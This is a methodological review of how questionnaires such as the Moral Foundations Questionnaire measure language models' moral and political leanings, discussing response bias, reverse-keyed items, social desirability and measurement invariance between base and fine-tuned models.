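Rozado's study is the best-known case of base models scoring near the political centre. Around the start of 2024, he gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. The conversational models scored left of centre on most tests. The base models scored close to neutral, and their results were mostly indistinguishable from those of a "fake model" whose answers Rozado chose at random.

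On average, 42 percent of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11 percent for the conversational models. Even the replies counted as valid were doubtful. Rozado checked a sample by hand and agreed with the automatic classifier on 93 percent of the conversational models' replies, but only 56 percent of the base models' replies. After correction for chance agreement, the figures were 0.91 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. He called the base-model results suggestive but inconclusive.

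A model can score at the centre because its opinions are consistently moderate or because its strong opinions cancel out. Rozado thought the second was true of his base models. Aldahoul and colleagues add a third possibility from research on voters, which is having no opinions at all. For a base model, this includes having no scorable answers, and Rozado's random answerer shows how similar that can look to balance. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern using 25 US Census Bureau questions on topics such as sex and health insurance. When they averaged over different orders of the options, base models of every size gave each answer nearly the same probability.

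A base model that answered the MFQ at random would seem conservative, judged by the difference between its individualizing and binding scores. If every rating from 0 to 5 is equally likely, each foundation averages 2.5 and the difference is zero. The difference is about 0.89 for politically moderate Americans and smaller for conservatives. Fine-tuning that only taught the model to answer like an average American would therefore appear to move its values to the left.

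Collecting more answer sheets would not expose the error either. The difference on one random answer sheet has a standard deviation of about 0.64, but the average of 50 sheets has a standard error of only 0.09, so a researcher would get a precise estimate that does not measure the model's values.

The first safeguard is to use the same procedure before and after fine-tuning. This avoids the problem Mohammadi and colleagues had with GPT-4o, but Rozado used one procedure throughout and still could not interpret the results from his base models. The same prompt may also pose a different task to the base model than to the fine-tuned one. Haller and colleagues gave both versions the special markers that separate a user's turns from an assistant's. These markers are familiar to the fine-tuned model but probably not to the base model.

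Counting invalid answers helps more, because it shows whether the ability to answer changed along with the score. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the base versions of Falcon, Llama and Qwen gave valid answers to 41, 46 and 45 of the 46 items, and the fine-tuned versions to 42, 46 and 46. The counts barely changed, so a new ability to answer cannot explain the models' shift to the left. When the score comes from option probabilities, the equivalent of this count is the total probability of the options, which renormalization discards.

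A model can answer every question in the right format without responding to their content, as OLMo did, so a study also needs items with an expected response. The MFQ already has one, an unscored question about skill at mathematics. If a model rates mathematical skill as being just as relevant to right and wrong as cruelty, its ratings aren't usable. Researchers could also add nonsense statements, such as "A good citizen is heavier than the country", and check whether their ratings differ from those of real items. Rozado's random answerer serves a similar purpose but shows only what chance results look like, while nonsense items would also detect a model that rates everything 4.

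Haller and colleagues could check a model's predictions against what each politician had really said. Always guessing the majority answer would have been right 61.6 percent of the time on average. The 70-billion-parameter Llama base model was right 54.5 percent of the time, and its fine-tuned version 83.9 percent. On redistribution, however, the base model was right 82 percent of the time, against 52 percent for the majority guess. Some of its answers clearly depended on what the prompt said, which suggests that researchers should judge item by item whether a base model's answers can be scored. Haller and colleagues note that a model with poor accuracy can still have a real political lean.

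Another option is to teach the model the answer format first. Liu and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning on a corpus that represented two opposing groups equally, and in most cases the resulting models favoured neither group. This gives a clean starting point for studying later fine-tuning, but because the researchers created it themselves, it can't show what the model learned in pretraining. Teaching the format with questions about arithmetic or the weather would interfere less with what the model had learned. It would also test whether the left-leaning answers of conversational models come from the pretraining corpus and become visible only once fine-tuning, even if neutral, teaches a model to answer questions. Rozado could not rule out this explanation.

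A model may have learned about morality even if its questionnaire answers can't be scored. Yu and colleagues searched the internal activity of seven base models for directions that corresponded to the five foundations. They derived the directions from short moral scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. Every direction separated the posts to some extent in every model, although the weakest may have done only slightly better than chance.

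Yu and colleagues then pushed the models' activity along these directions while the models answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose or fell almost in proportion to the push, so even a base model's option probabilities can carry moral information. For the same relative push, however, scores moved more than three times as far in the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as in its base version, while in the Qwen family they moved two to four times as far in the base versions as in the fine-tuned ones. A one-point change on the MFQ-2 may therefore correspond to quite different internal changes before and after fine-tuning.

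## Whether scores reflect the questions or a habit of answering

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues suggested that their models may have scored high on every foundation simply because they tended to agree with statements. Survey researchers call this habit acquiescence, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 percent in people. Acquiescence is one form of response bias, which also includes tendencies to disagree or to favour a particular option label. If such habits account for the scores, the second premise fails.

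### Separating the trait from the habit

Personality tests account for a habit of agreeing by wording some items in the opposite direction. "I worry about things" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism, because agreement raises the score. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, because agreement lowers it. An anxious person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while someone who agrees with everything says yes to both.

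Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this as a model of a single answer:

*x* = *m* + *k*(θ − *m*) + *b* + ε

Here *x* is the answer, *m* the midpoint of the scale and θ the respondent's true trait level. The sign *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias *b* is positive for a respondent who leans toward the high end of the scale and negative for one who leans toward the low end, and ε is noise. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves a forward mean *F* and a reverse mean *R*:

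*F* = θ + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

The trait raises one mean and lowers the other, whereas the bias raises both. Subtracting the equations therefore eliminates the bias, and adding them eliminates the trait:

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*) / 2

*b* = (*F* + *R*) / 2 − *m*

Suppose a model answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with a forward mean of 4.2 and a reverse mean of 3.8. Its trait level is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2 and its bias is 4.0 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report a strong trait of 4.2, although the model is barely above the midpoint and mostly tends to pick high numbers. A second model with means of 4.2 and 1.8 has a trait level of 4.2 and no bias, but the researcher would need the reverse items to distinguish it from the first.

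The same idea applies to a group of respondents. The correlation ρ between their forward and reverse means is negative if they differ mainly in the trait and positive if they differ mainly in bias. Under the model, ignoring noise, bias accounts for (1 + ρ) / 2 of the variation between respondents.

### Fifty-six assistants and their human comparison groups

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 language models fine-tuned to act as assistants on the five scales of a 300-item personality inventory and on 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The study also used human data from 20,993 people for personality and 1,507 for risk. The researchers gave each model every item in a new conversation and recorded its most probable permitted answer.

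| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forward and reverse means, five personality traits | +0.61 to +0.81 | −0.69 to −0.82 |
| Share of variation due to response bias | 81–90% | 9–16% |
| Correlation between an instrument's proportion of reverse-keyed items and its apparent consistency | −0.95 | −0.41 |

The second row follows from the first by the formula above, so it is not separate evidence. The correlations stayed between +0.55 and +0.74 after excluding the five models that gave the same number to every personality item. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation changed the correlations by at most 0.08.

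The third row concerns reliability. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, Cronbach's alpha across the models was 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, the average correlation between items fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task. This pattern held in all ten combinations of prompt and scoring method tested.

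Among the open models, larger ones were only slightly less biased. The correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count was between −0.14 and −0.25, and it was not significant for any trait. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice that median on openness and extraversion.

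The figure of 81–90 percent is the share of the differences between models that bias accounts for, not its share of any one model's score. If developers had trained all 56 assistants to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in the trait, and even small biases would account for most of the variation. That is probably not the main explanation, because the trait estimates clustered near the midpoint of the scale rather than at a shared high level. The figure also applies to the differences that a researcher studies when comparing models trained on different text.

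The biases also ran in both directions, which a tendency to agree with the user would not produce. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* mentions a study by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) that likewise found no consistent pattern, though on only 176 questions.

Meyer and colleagues tested no base models and used no moral questionnaire. A model's bias was fairly stable within one kind of instrument but less so across kinds, and it was larger on average for risk (0.51) than for personality (0.30). Researchers therefore cannot correct an MFQ score by subtracting a bias measured on a personality inventory. The lack of base models is an equal problem for comparisons before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could change the trait, the bias or both.

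### No reverse-keyed items in the MFQ or the MFQ-2

None of the 30 scored items on the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* is reverse-scored, even though the relevance part mixes good acts with bad ones. For example, one loyalty item is about love of country and another is about betraying one's group. Respondents rate how relevant each consideration is, so a high rating on either item raises the loyalty score.

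The two unscored items partly test for a habit of answering. A model that favours high numbers will rate skill at mathematics as morally relevant, and one that favours low numbers will disagree that doing good is better than doing bad. However, the mathematics item is in the relevance part and the other is in the agreement part, so a model that favours high numbers only in the agreement part would pass both.

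The MFQ-2 has no reverse-keyed items either. After survey researchers told them of problems with the agree–disagree format, Atari and colleagues replaced it with ratings of how well a statement describes the respondent. That may reduce acquiescence in people, but a preference for high numbers still raises all six scores.

Atari and colleagues' first pool of 116 items included reverse-keyed candidates, but none reached the final version. One was, in paraphrase, that other people's past suffering is not the respondent's problem, and another was about liking people with little respect for authority. In the United States, answers to the item about suffering had a correlation of −0.35 with the MFQ care score, as expected for a reversed item. In India the correlation was only −0.05. A habit of giving high ratings would weaken the negative correlation, because it raises both the item rating and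 the care score, though Indian respondents may instead have understood the item differently. Atari and colleagues dropped the item after the first study, along with two other care items, because they fit poorly with the rest. Selecting items for how well they fit together tends to remove the ones that would reveal a response bias.

Reliability figures for models are hard to interpret as a result. Alpha depends on the number of items *n* and their average correlation *r*:

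α = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a hypothetical group of models answers a six-item foundation scale. Suppose also that *r* is 0.61, the average that Meyer and colleagues found on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, and that bias accounts for 85 percent of the systematic variation. Alpha is then 0.90, higher than the 0.64 to 0.86 that Atari and colleagues found for the MFQ in people. Replacing three of the items with reverse-keyed ones, and flipping their scores in the usual way, lowers alpha to −0.08, because the covariance between items of opposite keying is the trait variance minus the bias variance. If bias accounts for 12 percent, roughly its share in people, the same replacement lowers alpha only from 0.90 to 0.87.

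A stable habit of answering would produce stable scores, so repeating the questionnaire doesn't show whether the scores reflect the questions. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used repeated runs of the MFQ-2 to assess how reliable and reproducible models' moral reasoning is, and *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* described MFQ scores as relatively stable across prompts.

### The conservative profile of GPT-3.5

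An early result shows how response bias can lead to a claim about training text. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) asked GPT-3.5 about its politics and then gave it the MFQ's relevance items, repeating this about a thousand times. It nearly always chose the strongly conservative option, or the strongly liberal one when they reversed the order of the options. They compared both sets of answers with those of human groups. The last two rows below are calculated from their averages.

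| | GPT-3.5 "liberals" | GPT-3.5 "conservatives" | Human liberals | Human moderates | Human conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.93 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.26 | 4.04 | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Loyalty | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 2.56 | 3.03 |
| Authority | 3.36 | 3.34 | 1.88 | 2.37 | 2.81 |
| Sanctity | 2.88 | 3.07 | 1.44 | 2.09 | 2.88 |
| Mean of all five | 3.34 | 3.35 | 2.67 | 2.89 | 3.13 |
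| Individualizing minus binding | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Park and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5 had right-leaning moral foundations whichever label it chose. When they added up the gaps on the five foundations, both sets of answers were closest to those of human conservatives. They guessed that this was because internet text, weighted by its visibility, leans conservative.

They also wrote that GPT-3.5 valued all five foundations highly. Its mean over the five was higher than that of any human group. This suggests another explanation. Conservatives tend to treat every foundation as important, according to UK Values' *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, so a respondent who rates everything highly will resemble them. For example, adding 0.8 to each of the human liberals' averages produces a profile that is 4.0 points away from the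 original liberals and only 3.6 from the conservatives, although the liberals' priorities haven't changed.

Bias alone cannot explain GPT-3.5's scores, however. The model rated loyalty at 2.1 to 2.2, about as low as liberals do, but rated authority higher than conservatives do, and adding the same number to every answer could not produce both results. The difference between its individualizing and binding scores was close to that of a moderate or somewhat to the right of one. Without reverse-keyed items, nobody can tell how much of its high authority score came from a habit of answering.

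### What subtraction removes

The difference score is an obvious defence against response bias. If the same bias *b* raises both averages, it disappears:

(θ_individualizing + *b*) − (θ_binding + *b*) = θ_individualizing − θ_binding

The defence works even when a model has one bias for relevance ratings and another for agreement ratings. Each foundation has three items of each kind, so both biases affect every foundation's score equally and cancel when foundations are compared.

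This balance holds only if the model answers every item. Suppose a model adds one point to its answer on every agreement item and nothing on relevance items, which raises each foundation's score by 0.5. If it declines to answer any of the three agreement items on sanctity, the binding average rises by only 0.33, and the difference grows by 0.17 for reasons unrelated to moral values.

Using only one part of the questionnaire can also distort comparisons with human norms. The human moderates in the table have a difference of 1.4 on the relevance items, compared with about 0.89 for American moderates on the full MFQ. Comparing a model's relevance score with the full-questionnaire norm could therefore make the model look half a point more liberal than it is. Wormley and colleagues found that people answer the two kinds of item differently, which is a reason to compare scores from the same kind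 of item.

Subtraction also fails at the ends of the scale. In this invented example, a model's unbiased answers would be 4 to every individualizing item and 2 to every binding item:

| Bias | Individualizing | Binding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| +2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| +3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A strong bias in either direction narrows the gap, as random answering does. Fine-tuning that only weakened the bias would therefore widen the gap and make the model appear to move to the left.

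Some habits stretch or shrink the differences between answers instead of shifting all the answers in the same direction. A model that avoids the ends of the scale might turn answers of 4 and 2 into 3.25 and 2.25, halving the difference. Meyer and colleagues left such habits out of their model to keep it simple.

Adding reverse-keyed moral items would be a more direct remedy, but researchers would first have to test them on people. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half the items instead, so that 5 sometimes means "strongly disagree". This would take less work, but nobody has tested it yet. It should reveal a preference for high numbers, but not a preference for the word "agree" regardless of the number beside it.

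### Socially desirable answers

People also adjust their answers toward what they think others will approve of. Reverse-keyed items do not detect this social desirability bias. Somebody who wants to appear calm will deny worrying and claim to stay calm, just as a truly calm person would. Meyer and colleagues note that this distortion becomes part of θ in the model above.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven base and fine-tuned models for a tendency to give socially approved answers. It used short descriptions of people in which details such as gender, religion and occupation varied independently. In human surveys, this method partly hides what the researcher is studying, so respondents have less reason to give the approved answer. In one of the four experiments, respondents played a landlord and rated on a five-point scale how likely they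 were to invite an applicant to a viewing. Human respondents rated trans women 0.21 points below men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points below men, but the fine-tuned version rated them 0.05 above.

In other tests, however, all eleven models leaned toward the stereotype overall when questions about people did not include enough information to answer them. Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger approving answers that the models learned in post-training. They did not test this by training models themselves, and many of the base models' answers were invalid. But the fine-tuned version of Llama 70B showed little stereotyping on questions about gender identity, so its change in ratings may be partly genuine.

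These experiments measured social bias rather than moral foundations, but the approved answer is at least as easy to spot in MFQ items. For example, few assistants would call cruelty irrelevant to right and wrong. If post-training teaches a model that concern for suffering sounds good and praise of chastity sounds old-fashioned, its individualizing score will rise and its binding score will fall. Subtracting one score from the other then adds the two distortions together. Replacing the MFQ with vignettes may not help, since the descriptions that made people more candid did not have that effect on the fine-tuned models.

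## Whether the same score means the same thing in different models

Even without response bias, two models could both score 3.0 for loyalty if one gave high ratings to the items about family and the other to those about the nation. Psychologists face the same problem when they compare countries, and they check for it by testing for measurement invariance. Nearly every comparison of two models' moral profiles depends on this invariance.

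### What invariance requires

A questionnaire is invariant if respondents with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. William Meredith gave this definition in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

F(*x* | ξ, *g*) = F(*x* | ξ)

where F is the distribution of the answers *x*, ξ is the trait level and *g* is the group. Once a researcher knows how loyal a respondent is, learning the respondent's country should not improve the prediction of the answers. With language models, the groups might be models trained on two corpora, or one model before and after fine-tuning.

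Researchers usually test this with an equation for each item:

*x* = τ + λξ + ε

The intercept τ is the expected answer from a respondent with a trait level of zero, which here means an average respondent. The loading λ is how far the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and ε is noise. Invariance has several levels:

- **Configural:** the same items belong to the same traits in every group. This allows no comparison of scores yet.
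- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit difference in the trait changes the answers by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare how traits relate to one another.
- **Scalar:** the intercepts are equal as well. Only now can researchers compare average scores.

Meredith's definition also requires the noise to have the same distribution in every group. But saying that one model values loyalty more than another is a claim about averages, so scalar invariance matters most here. Subtracting the binding score from the individualizing score removes a response bias that raises every intercept equally, but it does not help if only some intercepts differ between models.

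Suppose two models both have a loyalty trait one standard deviation above average. If each of the six loyalty items on the MFQ has an intercept of 2.5 and a loading of 0.5, both models answer 3.0 on every item. Now suppose one of them learned mainly from celebrity news, where betrayal usually means an affair, and this lowers the intercepts of two items by 1.5. Its loyalty score drops to (4 × 3.0 + 2 × 1.5) / 6 = 2.5. A researcher who assumed invariance would conclude that this model was a full standard deviation less loyal than the other. Its binding score would also fall by 0.17, making the model look slightly more liberal.

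Unequal loadings cause a different error. In the next example, both models have intercepts of 2.5, but their answers respond to the trait to different degrees:

| Trait level | Score with a loading of 1.0 | Score with a loading of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| +1.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The two models have the same trait level in every row, but the one that scores higher on loyalty changes from row to row. Models with different trait levels can also get the same score. The model with a loading of 1.0 scores 3.1 at a trait level of 0.6, and the other does so at 1.5.

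### The MFQ in different human groups

In people, the MFQ has a mixed record on these tests. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory* used the 20-item short form in 30 societies and found the five foundations, but the item loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures, so the form showed configural invariance without metric invariance. Atari and colleagues cite a test of the short form in 27 countries in which the five-factor model often could not separate some of the foundations. The two results conflict on whether the five foundations appear everywhere, but neither supports comparing average scores across cultures. Atari and colleagues also report that raw scores on the original MFQ are not directly comparable between Iran and the United States, because Iranians and Americans respond to the items in different patterns.

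Problems also appear within a single country. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* tested Dutch translations of both questionnaires on 1,496 students. Answers to the short MFQ supported fewer than five distinct foundations, and sanctity and fairness were very highly correlated. Among the Norwegians who filled in the full questionnaire, that correlation was only 0.22. The Dutch study suggests that the short form may be the cause, and that men and women may interpret some items differently. The five foundations did fit answers to the Sacredness Scale, which is built on the same theory, so the problem may come more from the MFQ's items than from the students' morals.

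Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people in five studies and found that no existing factor model fitted the MFQ adequately. Their own factor model keeps care and fairness but divides the binding foundations into five. Loyalty is split into loyalty to clan and loyalty to country, and purity is separated from sanctity. If they are right, the usual loyalty score averages two traits. A language model trained on family sagas could then get the same loyalty score as one trained on nationalist editorials, with the first scoring high on loyalty to clan and the second on loyalty to country.

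Atari and colleagues had better results with the MFQ-2, which they tested on 3,902 people in 19 nations. They used a method called alignment, which first lets every intercept and loading vary between nations instead of requiring them to be equal. It then sets each nation's average and spread on the trait so that most of these item parameters match closely and a few differ by a lot. By a common rule of thumb, a foundation passes if no more than 25 percent of its item parameters differ.

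| Foundation | Intercepts that differed between nations |
|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 11.4% |
| Authority | 16.7% |
| Equality | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 24.6% |
| Sanctity | 39.5% |

The loadings hardly differed, so the remaining problem was mostly with the intercepts, which a comparison of averages depends on. Loyalty passed narrowly. Of its 114 intercepts (six items in each of 19 nations), 28 differed, and one more would have put it over the limit.

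Sanctity failed the test of invariance between nations, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing its averages. The least consistent item likens the human body to a temple. Religious groups also differ most on Sanctity: Muslims averaged 3.94 on the five-point scale, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45. The test didn't compare religions, so much of this gap may be real. But a researcher who compares a model trained on sermons with one trained on secular news will probably find the largest difference on Sanctity, the scale with the weakest evidence that its scores are comparable.

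### Tests on language models

The evidence from models so far concerns personality and attitudes to work. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered the BFI-2, a 60-item personality inventory, as 100 fictional people. Each persona consisted of a few short statements, such as a love of hiking. In human data the items form five clear groups, one for each trait, but they did not form these groups in any of the three models' answers.

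They then measured how well the intended structure explained the answers, using a fit index on which 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum. With one factor for each trait, GPT-4 scored 0.78 and people scored 0.79. Dividing each trait into its three known facets, such as sociability and assertiveness for extraversion, raised the score for people to 0.90 but lowered GPT-4's to 0.55. Cronbach's alpha did not reveal GPT-4's poor fit. It was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2, compared with 0.87 for people.

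Sühr and colleagues could not compare loadings or intercepts because no language model's answers fitted the factor model acceptably. Their conclusion that the BFI-2 is not invariant between people and these models therefore concerns the configural level. The low fit alone would be weak evidence, since people's answers also fell below the usual minimum. The result for the facets is more convincing, because a refinement that described people's answers better described GPT-4's worse.

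Sühr and colleagues (2026) examine one item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people and 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in answers that the trait explains, which is 36 percent for people and about 6 percent for GPT-4.

This comparison shows less than it appears to. All 100 runs used the same model and prompt, so the human loading describes how 470 people differ, while GPT-4's describes how one respondent's answers vary on retesting. Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave each of them the same answer in every run. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is open to dispute.

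*Plausible but Not Valid* contains a larger test from 2026, in which 37 models answered four questionnaires about work using the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees. The researchers extracted factors from each model's answers and compared them with the factors in data from 263 real employees. Their measure was Tucker's φ, which for two sets of loadings *a* and *b* is

φ = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / √(Σ *aᵢ*² · Σ *bᵢ*²)

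The congruence coefficient φ equals 1 when a model factor and a human factor have exactly the same pattern of loadings. But φ can be high by chance, because the researchers first pair each model factor with the human factor it most resembles. To find out how high φ could get by chance, they shuffled the item labels 500 times and recalculated it after each shuffle.

| Questionnaire | Average φ | Average φ after shuffling | Models above chance |
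|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.83 | 0.37 | 30 of 30 |
| Work engagement | 0.86 | 0.76 | 27 of 37 |
| Engagement with change | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20 of 37 |
| Attitudes to change | 0.77 | 0.73 | 16 of 37 |

Seven models are missing from the first row because their job-performance answers gave no usable factors. Without the correction, work engagement would seem to be the questionnaire that the models reproduced best. With it, ten models were indistinguishable from chance on that questionnaire, including one with a φ of 0.856. The job-performance results show that a human factor structure can carry over to models, but results vary so much between questionnaires that none of these questionnaires can replace a test of the MFQ itself.

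The models' answers also tended to separate traits less clearly than people's answers did. By a standard criterion, 67 percent of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as distinct, compared with 33 percent in the human data. The researchers describe this as a drift toward a single evaluative axis. A similar drift in a moral questionnaire could reduce five foundations to one general dimension of strictness or approval.

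All these tests compare models with people, and two models that differ from people in the same way could still be comparable with each other. But there are signs that models differ from people in different ways. When Sühr and colleagues ran the BFI-2 without personas in 2023, fixing only the first answer to create some variation, Llama 2's answers formed two components and GPT-4's did not. The 2026 audit also included an attempt at a formal test of invariance, but the factor models did not converge reliably.

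### Models trained on different text

Models trained on different corpora may learn different meanings for a word such as "purity" or "authority". This could easily affect scores on the sanctity scale of the MFQ-2, because its six items are only loosely related even when people answer them. The table gives the items' loadings from Atari and colleagues, along with invented answers for a model trained on sermons and a model trained on alternative-health magazines.

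| Sanctity item, paraphrased | Loading in people | Sermons | Health magazines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chastity is an important virtue | 0.84 | 4 | 2 |
| Admiration for virginity until marriage | 0.79 | 4 | 2 |
| Unease about a harmless sexual fetish | 0.48 | 3 | 2 |
| Dislike of foul language | 0.29 | 3 | 2 |
| Natural medicines over identical synthetic ones | 0.25 | 1 | 5 |
| The body is like a temple | 0.21 | 3 | 5 |
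| **Mean** | | **3.0** | **3.0** |

Both models have a mean sanctity score of 3.0. The sermon model's score comes mostly from sexual morality, which is mainly what the scale measures in people, while the other model's score comes mostly from ideas about health. A researcher who published only the means would report that the models had learned equal concern for sanctity from the two corpora.

Authority can have the same problem. The authorities who deserve respect might be police officers and parents in one side's political commentary, judges and public-health officials in the other side's, and masters, husbands and kings in a nineteenth-century corpus. Three models, each trained on one of these sources, could agree equally strongly that children should learn respect for authority. None of the studies above tested a moral questionnaire on models trained on different text, so the size of such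 effects is unknown.

### One model before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may change how a model uses a scale, so scores may not be comparable even between a model and its own fine-tuned version, though both learned their vocabulary from the same pretraining corpus. If fine-tuning raises a loading from 0.4 to 1.0, the score of a model with a trait level of 1.5 rises from 3.1 to 4.0 with no change in its values, as in the table of loadings above.

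Yu and colleagues' experiments also suggest that fine-tuning can change how strongly a model's answers respond to whatever underlies them. When they pushed models' internal activity by equal amounts, MFQ-2 scores moved by different amounts before and after fine-tuning. The sizes of these shifts are not loadings in the strict sense, because a push on internal activity is not a trait level.

Intercepts can change too. In 2026 Sühr and colleagues made this point about MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Further training on legal text could raise a model's overall score, but calling that a gain in general intelligence would be absurd. They conclude that researchers cannot take invariance for granted even between language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Similarly, training a model to condemn cruelty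 to animals could raise its score on the MFQ item about that subject, and therefore its care score, without changing how it responds to other kinds of suffering.

Looking at the items one by one gives a partial check. If fine-tuning increased the loyalty trait itself, the answers to all six loyalty items should rise roughly in proportion to their loadings. A rise in only one of them points to a changed intercept. But comparing two versions of a model is not enough to settle the question. Even if the loadings are known and unchanged, the six items give only six differences, but the researcher must work out seven unknowns: the change in the trait and the change in each intercept. The researcher therefore has to assume that at least one item kept its meaning.

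### Where the respondents would come from

Testing invariance properly takes many respondents. A five-factor model of the MFQ has 30 intercepts, 30 loadings, 30 noise variances and 10 correlations between foundations, for a total of 100 numbers to estimate in each group. With 30 respondents or fewer, the standard method does not work, because the data cannot show how 30 items vary together. Atari and colleagues had an average of about 205 people per nation.

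Few studies of language models have samples close to that size. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, compared the cultural values of 20 models. They warn that with only 11 to 20 models, a statistical test meant to have a 5 percent false-positive rate can have an actual rate of 8 to 12 percent. Public collections are much larger. Sühr and colleagues mention a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, but many of these derive from a few pretrained models, so they are not independent respondents.

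The respondents must also differ in the trait. A loading is the covariance of the answer with the trait divided by the variance of the trait,

λ = Cov(*x*, ξ) / Var(ξ)

and it cannot be estimated if everyone has the same trait level. This limits what researchers can learn from training a model many times on one corpus with different random starting points, or seeds. If the runs produce nearly identical values, they show how much the scores vary by chance and very little about the loadings.

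Checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, differ more from one another, but they all come from the same training run. Early checkpoints can barely answer a questionnaire and late ones answer it fluently, so scores on different items may rise and fall together because the model is learning to use the scale. A researcher could easily mistake this improvement for a moral trait.

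Personas are the easiest source of variation, and both of the larger tests above relied on them. But the variation comes from the prompts, so the resulting factors describe how a model portrays differences between people. Personas can also change how a model uses the response scale. Andersen and Dichas used the MFQ's two unscored items as an attention check. One model, Qwen3-8B, had a 99 percent chance of passing when 1 was the low end of the scale, but only about 30 percent when they reversed the numbers. With a short description of an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, its chance of passing on the reversed scale rose to about 98 percent. Because the persona affected both the model's handling of the scale and the values it expressed, its scores with and without the persona are not strictly comparable.

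Giving several models the same few hundred personas would still be worthwhile, because a difference in loadings or intercepts would be a good reason not to compare the models' scores. If the loadings and intercepts matched, we would know only that the models portray other people in comparable ways, not whether their default profiles are comparable.

Andersen and Dichas put each item to the models in a fresh conversation, so one model's answers to different items are independent and cannot show whether its foundations are correlated as they were in the Norwegian sample. They acknowledge this and compare the order of the averages instead. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 for sanctity, compared with 20.0 for the Norwegians, which they describe as a break in the binding cluster. But foundations form a cluster when their scores rise and fall together, and a high average for sanctity doesn't show that it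 has stopped varying with loyalty and authority.

Models built for the purpose may be better respondents. Sühr and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers can alter a model's data or parameters and see whether the measurements change accordingly, which psychologists cannot do with people. Someone comparing two newspapers could train a few hundred small models on mixtures of their text, ranging from all of one to all of the other. The models would then differ in the trait, and there would be enough of them to estimate loadings. However, small models may not give answers that can be scored.

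### A comparison that assumes invariance

Kirgis compared 21 models with Americans who rated the same moral vignettes. For each vignette, he subtracted the average human rating from the model's rating, then averaged the differences within each moral foundation. If models interpret a vignette differently from people, the resulting difference in ratings enters this average and looks like a difference in values.

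The models differed most from the human sample on loyalty, where they were more lenient. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty in these vignettes, and that developers train models to be honest. For example, the employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year is disloyal but candid. A model could care about loyalty as much as people do and still rate this act leniently because it values his candour. In the equation above, the loyalty vignettes would then have lower intercepts for models, while the trait could be the same.

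The vignettes also include breaches of social norms that involve no moral foundation, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Most models outside the Grok and Llama families rated these breaches about 0, below the human average. This gap can't come from a difference in moral foundations, so it suggests people and models use the low end of the scale differently.

Models may spread their ratings more widely than people do. Suppose a model's ratings are always 30 percent farther from the midpoint of 2 than people's ratings are. An act that people rate 2.8 then gets 3.04, and an act that they rate 1.2 gets 0.96. If people consider the care vignettes worse than the loyalty vignettes, this wider spread alone would make the model look stricter than people about care and more lenient about loyalty, which is the pattern Kirgis found. He could test this explanation by comparing only vignettes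 that people rate as equally wrong.

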